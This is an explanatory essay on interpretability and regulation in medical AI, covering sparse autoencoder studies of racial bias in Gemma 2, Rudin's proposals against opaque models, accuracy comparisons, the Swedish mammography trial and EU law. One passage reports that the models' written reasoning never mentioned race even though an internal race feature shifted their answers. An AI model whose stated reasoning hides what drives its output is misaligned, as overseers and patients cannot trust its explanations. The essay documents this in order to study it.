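As a language model processes text, each layer of the network turns every token into a long list of numbers, called an activation. These numbers are hard to read because each one takes part in representing many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites the list as a sum of more readable features:

h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

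Here h is the activation and b is a constant. Each d is a fixed pattern the autoencoder has learned, and each z is that pattern's strength in the current text. The autoencoder is trained to reproduce h accurately while keeping nearly all the strengths at zero, which is why it is called "sparse".

In an invented example, an activation has only two numbers, and the autoencoder has learned three features: (1, 0) for infection, (0, 1) for dialysis and (0.6, 0.8) for pregnancy. The activation (3, 4) could be 3 parts infection and 4 parts dialysis, or 5 parts pregnancy. Both combinations add up to (3, 4), but training favours the second because it uses one feature instead of two. Real autoencoders have thousands of features. Nobody chooses them in advance, so in principle they could include something that nobody had thought to look for.

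The features have no labels until somebody looks at the text that activates them. Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, found that labels based on ordinary text can be misleading in medicine. One feature was labelled "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in hospital notes it responded to heart valve replacements. So they had another language model write new labels from clinical text.

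Ahsan and Wallace studied two small versions of Google's Gemma 2, with about 16,000 features each. They used the features to predict whether a hospital patient was Black or white, although only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race. The most useful feature responded to phrases such as "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration. On its own, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger.

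The researchers tested whether the feature affected the models' answers by increasing its strength while asking each model, for 500 summaries of hospital stays, whether the patient might become belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Increasing the strength of a feature for white patients lowered the share by 1 point in the smaller model and raised it by 9 in the larger one.

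None of the written reasoning mentioned race as a factor, although the models had named a race at the top of their answers because the researchers asked them to. In one example, the model changed its answer from no to yes and cited the patient's stress, anxiety and psychiatric medication. This is the clearest medical case here in which looking inside a model revealed something its reasoning left out.

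However, the feature also responds to gunshot wounds and prison, so boosting it may have made the model treat patients as more violent as well as "more Black". The 51 and 80 points also don't measure how much a patient's race affects the model in normal use, because the boost was artificial.

Ahsan and Wallace then tried to correct the bias by switching the feature off. This worked fairly well when they asked the models to invent a patient with a particular condition. The table gives the share of invented patients who were Black.

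| Condition | Original model | With an instruction to avoid stereotypes | With the feature switched off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | 88% | 64% | 46% |
| High blood pressure in pregnancy | 85% | 71% | 52% |
| Uterine fibroids | 99% | 84% | 73% |

On more realistic tasks, the repair mostly failed. The researchers took real summaries of hospital stays, changed only the stated race, and asked whether the patient was at risk of one of these conditions. They also asked whether patients in invented scenarios should get pain medication. The answers differed by race in all five combinations of model and task, though in one the difference favoured Black patients. Switching off all the features they had identified as race-related reduced the difference slightly in two combinations and had no effect in the other three.

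The largest difference was for fibroids, where describing the patient as Black raised the log odds of a "yes" by 0.51. That would raise a 50% probability of a "yes" to about 62%. With the features switched off, it would still rise to about 61%. Telling the models not to make assumptions based on race reduced the difference in four of the five combinations, but for cocaine abuse it overcorrected and made "yes" more likely for white patients.

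Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, information about race may be spread across many features, including ones for medical conditions. Editing the graphs of an additive model poses a similar problem when asthma and inhaler prescriptions share an effect. With a language model, it is harder to tell which other features carry the information, and switching them off could remove medical knowledge the model needs.

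Ahsan and Wallace did not choose cocaine or prison in advance, but they did set out to study race, so their work doesn't settle whether this method could have revealed the asthma rule to somebody who wasn't looking for it. Reading all 16,000 features at one minute each would take about 270 hours, and that covers only one layer of a small model. It would be quicker to estimate how much each feature affects a particular answer, such as "send the patient home", and read only the most influential ones. Ahsan and Wallace calculated such effects, but concentrated on the features related to race.

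A feature's label would not show how the feature affects the model's answers. A feature for asthma might make the model more cautious or less. To find out, somebody would have to change the feature's strength and see how the answers change, which requires access to the network's internal numbers. Anyone can download Gemma 2 and examine those numbers, but a hospital that uses ChatGPT or Claude would have to rely on the company that made it.

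## Should opaque models be barred from high-stakes decisions?

A hospital that cannot examine a company's model must either trust the company or do without the model. Rudin's main proposal would often rule out trusting the company, because it would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Critics reply that doctors have always used treatments nobody fully understands, and that careful testing protects patients better than explanations do.

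### Rudin's two proposals

Rudin's argument begins with companies' financial incentives. A company that charges for each prediction could lose its income if customers could calculate the answer themselves from a short formula. The company also seldom loses money from its mistakes. A typing error in a risk score may keep someone in prison for extra years without any loss to the firm that sold the score.

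COMPAS, a secret score used in American courts, needs more than 130 facts about each person. On records from Broward County, Florida, it was about as accurate as Rudin's short list of rules about age, sex and prior offences. If staff get 1% of entries wrong, a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with 3% for a form with three entries. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to account for it themselves, and Rudin thinks many may not know it is missing.

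Under the first proposal, selling an opaque model when an equally accurate interpretable one exists could count as false advertising. Because the rule would remove much of the profit from some models, Rudin suggests paying developers a lump sum and releasing their models to the public. She accepts that a rule applied too broadly could discourage companies from doing useful work.

The second, weaker proposal would require an organisation that introduces an opaque model to report how accurate interpretable methods are at the same task. Buyers could then decide whether the extra accuracy was worth having, and sellers would at least have to try building an interpretable model.

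### How much accuracy do readable models give up?

Rudin calls the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability a myth, at least for structured data (tables whose columns have a clear meaning, such as age or blood pressure). Rudin points out that no data support a chart from DARPA, the American defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling smoothly as models become easier to explain. In a 2018 competition, the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build an opaque model of loan defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did just as well as opaque ones, and an additive model that Rudin had helped to build won a prize.

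Rudin suspects that many datasets allow a large number of different models with almost the same accuracy, and that a large enough collection will probably include one that people can read. D'Amour and colleagues saw the same abundance as a danger, because models with equal scores can follow different rules, but it also gives developers a choice. The algorithm that produced Rudin's rules about arrests searches for a short, accurate model by minimising

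share of training cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

The developer chooses λ, the penalty for each rule in the model. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so reduces error by at least one percentage point.

Reading a model can also help make the next version more accurate. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpreting the results and then correcting the data improved performance much more.

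Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on structured data. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off* (Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues, 2026) evaluated interpretable models, mainly additive ones, and other researchers regard the results as strong evidence against a trade-off. *BAM* (Koike, 2026) compared the explainable boosting machine, the additive model that doctors checked in Münster, with boosted trees and a neural network on six public datasets. The table shows the better result of the two opaque models.

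| Task | Measure | Explainable boosting machine | Better opaque model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival on the *Titanic* | AUC (higher is better) | 0.865 | 0.852 |
| Income in census records | AUC | 0.929 | 0.928 |
| Diabetes | AUC | 0.831 | 0.824 |
| California house prices | Error (lower is better) | 0.462 | 0.469 |
| Wine quality | Error | 0.667 | 0.633 |
| Bicycle hire | Error | 49.4 | 40.6 |

Several of these gaps are too small to matter, and Koike mostly used default settings, so careful tuning could change them. But the readable model's error on bicycle hire was 22% larger. Demand probably depends on combinations of features, such as the hour, the weather and whether people are at work, while this model combines at most two at a time.

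Suppose an alarm sounds whenever an odd number of three switches are on. Knowing the positions of only one or two switches doesn't help predict the alarm, so a model made of single-feature graphs and two-feature heat maps would learn nothing. A decision tree using all three could be right every time. Few illnesses work like this, but *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) also reports that additive models lose accuracy where such combinations dominate, while remaining competitive with neural networks on small tables.

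Koike also warns that the explainable boosting machine's graphs can be too jagged for anyone to check properly. Koike's alternative adds up 15 smooth hills and valleys, each over two features. Its AUC was at most 0.017 lower on the three yes-or-no tasks, but its error on bicycle hire rose to 66.0. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, tested another compact model on 40 datasets, 16 of them artificial. Its average AUC was within 0.014 of tuned boosted trees, and it had 14 to 28 times fewer parts to read. So a model that people can check in practice may be slightly less accurate than one that is readable only in principle.

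Tabular foundation models are a newer challenge to Rudin's claim. These are neural networks pretrained on many tables so that they can make predictions from a new table without further training. *TabTune* (2025), which presents software for using these models, reports that they are typically 2 to 4 percentage points more accurate than boosted trees. In *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), one such model, TabPFN-3, beat a leading boosted-tree program on 13 of 14 loan-default datasets.

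A gain of 2 to 4 percentage points means 20 to 40 more correct predictions per 1,000 people. If hospitals saw similar gains, the best opaque models would outperform readable ones, and Rudin's first proposal would permit them. Her second proposal would still be useful, because buyers would learn how large the gap was.

Both proposals depend on a fair comparison, but a seller of an opaque model has a reason to compare it with a weak interpretable one. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 interpretable methods across 216 datasets and found no stable ranking on classification tasks, so a seller who tried only one method could easily miss the best. Methods designed to produce very short models also took much longer to train.

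Even a properly run test can favour the wrong model. A readable pneumonia model that used only signs of disease would probably have scored lower on held-out X-rays than the network that exploited differences between hospitals, so the network would have passed a rule based on held-out accuracy. Regulators would need data from other hospitals to catch this problem, and doctors' judgement to catch faults like the asthma rule.

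Someone also has to build a readable model to compete with the opaque one. Researchers in Leiden have built one to help decide when patients can leave intensive care, according to Leiden Bio Science Park's *LUMC develops explainable AI to help decide when ICU patients are ready*. The model, trained on ten years of records, sorts patients into five risk groups. Its rules are unordered, so a doctor can read one without first working through the others. Patients whose white blood cell count rose sharply in their last 24 hours returned more than three times as often as average. That makes medical sense because the rise may signal an infection, and a doctor can respond by ordering tests or delaying the discharge.

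No hospital uses the Leiden model yet. Doctors would need to check its low-risk groups with particular care, since unusually good treatment on the ward may have kept patients out of intensive care.

### The case for testing instead of explaining

Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century without knowing how it relieves pain, and it is still uncertain why lithium stabilises mood. They prescribe both because there is good evidence that the drugs help. The philosopher Alex John London, among others, would judge medical AI the same way. Under this position, which *The Allure of Simplicity* calls reliabilism, accuracy matters more than explainability, and models should meet the same standards of evidence as other medical interventions.

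Convincing explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed they were wrong. Another trial gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, and researchers stopped it early because cancer and death were more common among those taking the supplements. Doctors can make the same mistake with a readable model if they treat a correlation in a graph as a cause.

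A reliabilist can also argue that the problem in the asthma case was using the model for the wrong task, since it correctly predicted risk under current care. If hospitals could use a model only for tasks it had been tested on, they could not have used this one to decide which patients to send home, whether or not anyone had read its rules.

In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods for explaining a model's decisions about individual patients are unlikely to make those decisions safer or fairer. They recommend rigorous internal and external validation, and warn against requiring models in clinical use to be explainable.

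This view is closer to Rudin's than it may seem, since she distrusts post-hoc explanations too. Ghassemi also sees a use for transparency. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi said that explanations can help auditors find a model's flaws and biases, but doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. In Ghassemi's research, experts rated advice as less reliable if they thought it came from AI, but this general scepticism did not protect them, because they were as likely as non-experts to base their decisions on the advice.

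Validation is weaker evidence than the trials behind a drug. It usually compares predictions with past records, so it would have missed the asthma fault in any hospital that treated asthmatics the same way. A randomised trial compares what happens to patients with and without the model. The comparison with drugs is also weak because a model's performance can change with the scanners, the records and the way doctors treat people, while a pill contains the same substance in every hospital.

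Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, argue that clinical validation alone cannot prevent people from losing control of AI. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard add that a less accurate but interpretable model may sometimes serve patients better, because the benefit depends on how doctors use its output. Suppose an opaque model detects 90 of 100 cases and doctors act on 70% of its correct warnings, while an interpretable model detects 85 and doctors act on 80%. Doctors would then treat 63 people with the opaque model and 68 with the interpretable one. But they might also act on more of the interpretable model's false warnings, as the experiments with explanations suggest.

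### What the Swedish mammography trial showed

The reliabilists' best case is a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with AI or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read each mammogram (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes the software, Transpara, as a convolutional neural network. Such a network learns its own visual patterns, and nobody can read it as a list of rules.

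Transpara scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a 10. The software also helped the radiologists detect suspicious areas.

| Result | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, as a share of all cancers | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Women without cancer who were correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

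Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, include those that the radiologists missed and those that grew quickly. They were 12% less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers had designed the trial to show that AI was not much worse, which they defined as at most 20% more interval cancers, and the upper end of the confidence interval was just within that limit.

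The gain in cancers found at screening was statistically significant (p = 0.031) but is easy to misread. With about 53,000 women in each group, the rates imply about 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without. The percentages in the first row imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. Radiologists therefore found about 76 more cancers with AI, while interval cancers fell by only about 11.

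Some of the extra cancers would probably have appeared at a later screening, and treating them earlier may help those women. Others might never have caused trouble, in which case treating them was unnecessary. The results don't include deaths, so they don't show how many women benefited.

The trial is still far better evidence than a high AUC on stored images. If Transpara had learned to recognise scanners instead of tumours, it would have sent the wrong mammograms to a second radiologist, and the AI group would probably have done worse. The trial could test for that harm without anyone explaining the network.

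However, the trial tested the software together with radiologists, at least one of whom read every mammogram, so it does not justify letting the software work alone. It also tested version 1.7. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 87.1% for version 1.7. Because the score decides who gets a second reader, a clinic that installs the new version is not using quite the system the trial tested, even if the new version appears to be better.

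Rudin's first proposal would ban Transpara only if someone built an equally accurate interpretable model. The trial therefore doesn't refute her proposal, but it shows how well such a model would have to perform.

### What would a trial have done for people with asthma?

Imagine a trial of the pneumonia model with 10,000 patients, one in ten of whom has asthma. Half the patients receive the usual care. The hospital treats the other half as the model suggests and denies intensive care to those with asthma. The table uses the same invented death rates as before.

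| Patients | Deaths with usual care | Deaths with the model |
|---|---|---|
| 500 with asthma in each group | 46 | 100 |
| 4,500 without asthma in each group | 495 | 495 |
| All 5,000 | 541 (10.8%) | 595 (11.9%) |

The fault could show up in the trial only as extra deaths among people with asthma, 54 more than under usual care. Even then, the overall difference in deaths would not be statistically significant (p is about 0.09). If the model also saved 54 other patients by improving decisions about their care, total deaths would be equal and the model would appear safe.

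Comparing only the patients with asthma would make the harm obvious, and a committee monitoring deaths might stop the trial early. But researchers would have to plan that comparison. They might well do so for asthma, a known risk factor, and still overlook a group that nobody was worried about. The Swedish researchers checked whether the gain in detection held across ages and breast densities, but even their huge trial had only about 175 interval cancers, too few to reveal much about a rare group.

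A team with a readable model can find and remove the asthma rule before a trial begins. The team still needs the trial, because a graph cannot show whether patients will do better once doctors start using the model.

How much accuracy to give up for a readable model depends on how often opaque models hide serious faults. Suppose a readable model would cause 10 more deaths than an opaque one in a hospital that treats 1,000 asthmatics. Suppose also that the opaque model has a 10% chance of hiding the asthma rule, which would cause 108 extra deaths, and that reading a model always reveals such a rule. The expected extra deaths are then almost equal, at 10 for the readable model and 10.8 for the opaque one. The opaque model would be much better if the chance of a hidden fault were 1%, and much worse if it were 50%. Nobody has a good estimate of the real chance, and reading a model does not always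 reveal its faults, since the data scientists missed most of the planted faults in their charts.

### What could a readable model offer a radiologist?

Rudin and colleagues say that researchers have designed many interpretable networks for images without losing accuracy, even on the hardest benchmarks. One kind compares parts of a new picture with prototypes, which are parts of training pictures that the network has selected as typical of a category. To identify a bird, it might compare the head, throat and feathers with those of a known sparrow. Its score for each category is a weighted sum:

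score = w₁ × similarity to prototype 1 + w₂ × similarity to prototype 2 + …

In an invented example, a model compares a lump on a mammogram with a spiky-edged tumour, which has a weight of 2, and a smooth-edged harmless cyst, which has a weight of −1. The lump's similarity is 0.9 to the tumour and 0.3 to the cyst, so its cancer score is (2 × 0.9) − (1 × 0.3) = 1.5. A radiologist who thought the edges were smooth could see exactly where they disagreed with the model. Post-hoc heat maps don't show this as definitely, and *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* describes such explanations as unstable and only partly faithful to the model.

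Prototypes would also help a developer check the whole network. If one of the prototypes for pneumonia were the metal token in the corner of an X-ray, a radiologist would object at once. Rudin goes further and writes that in the study of X-rays from different hospitals, such a clue "would never have gone unnoticed" with an interpretable model, or even an explained one. That is too confident, because a prototype shows which two patches the network scores as similar, but not whether it is responding to their shape, their contrast or the sharpness of a particular scanner's images.

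Rudin reports that her group's early prototype networks were about as accurate as the opaque networks they came from. She also co-wrote a 2021 paper on a case-based network that classifies breast masses on mammograms. But classifying a mass is a narrower task than screening, where most mammograms contain no cancer. *Augmentation or erosion?* summarises the interim results of the Swedish trial, in which radiologists with AI found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women. Under Rudin's rule, a readable network could replace Transpara only if it found those few cancers equally well.

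### What European law requires

European law gives people a right to an explanation but does not require readable models. Article 86 of the EU AI Act entitles them to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies to most of the high-risk systems in Annex III, such as those that price health insurance, when a decision based on them significantly affects a person. Mammography software is classed as high-risk separately, as a medical device, so Article 86 does not cover it.

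Under the act as passed in 2024, this right starts on 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to December 2027, so it is uncertain how far people can rely on the right before then.

The act does not explicitly say that an explanation must be faithful. Rudin raised the same doubt about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, and warned that poor explanations could undermine it. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice partly resolved that doubt in a case about a customer who was refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit check. It ruled that the GDPR entitles people to learn the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. A plausible explanation from a separate model would be unlikely to meet that standard if it did not match how the original model worked. The court added that handing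 over a complex formula would not be enough.
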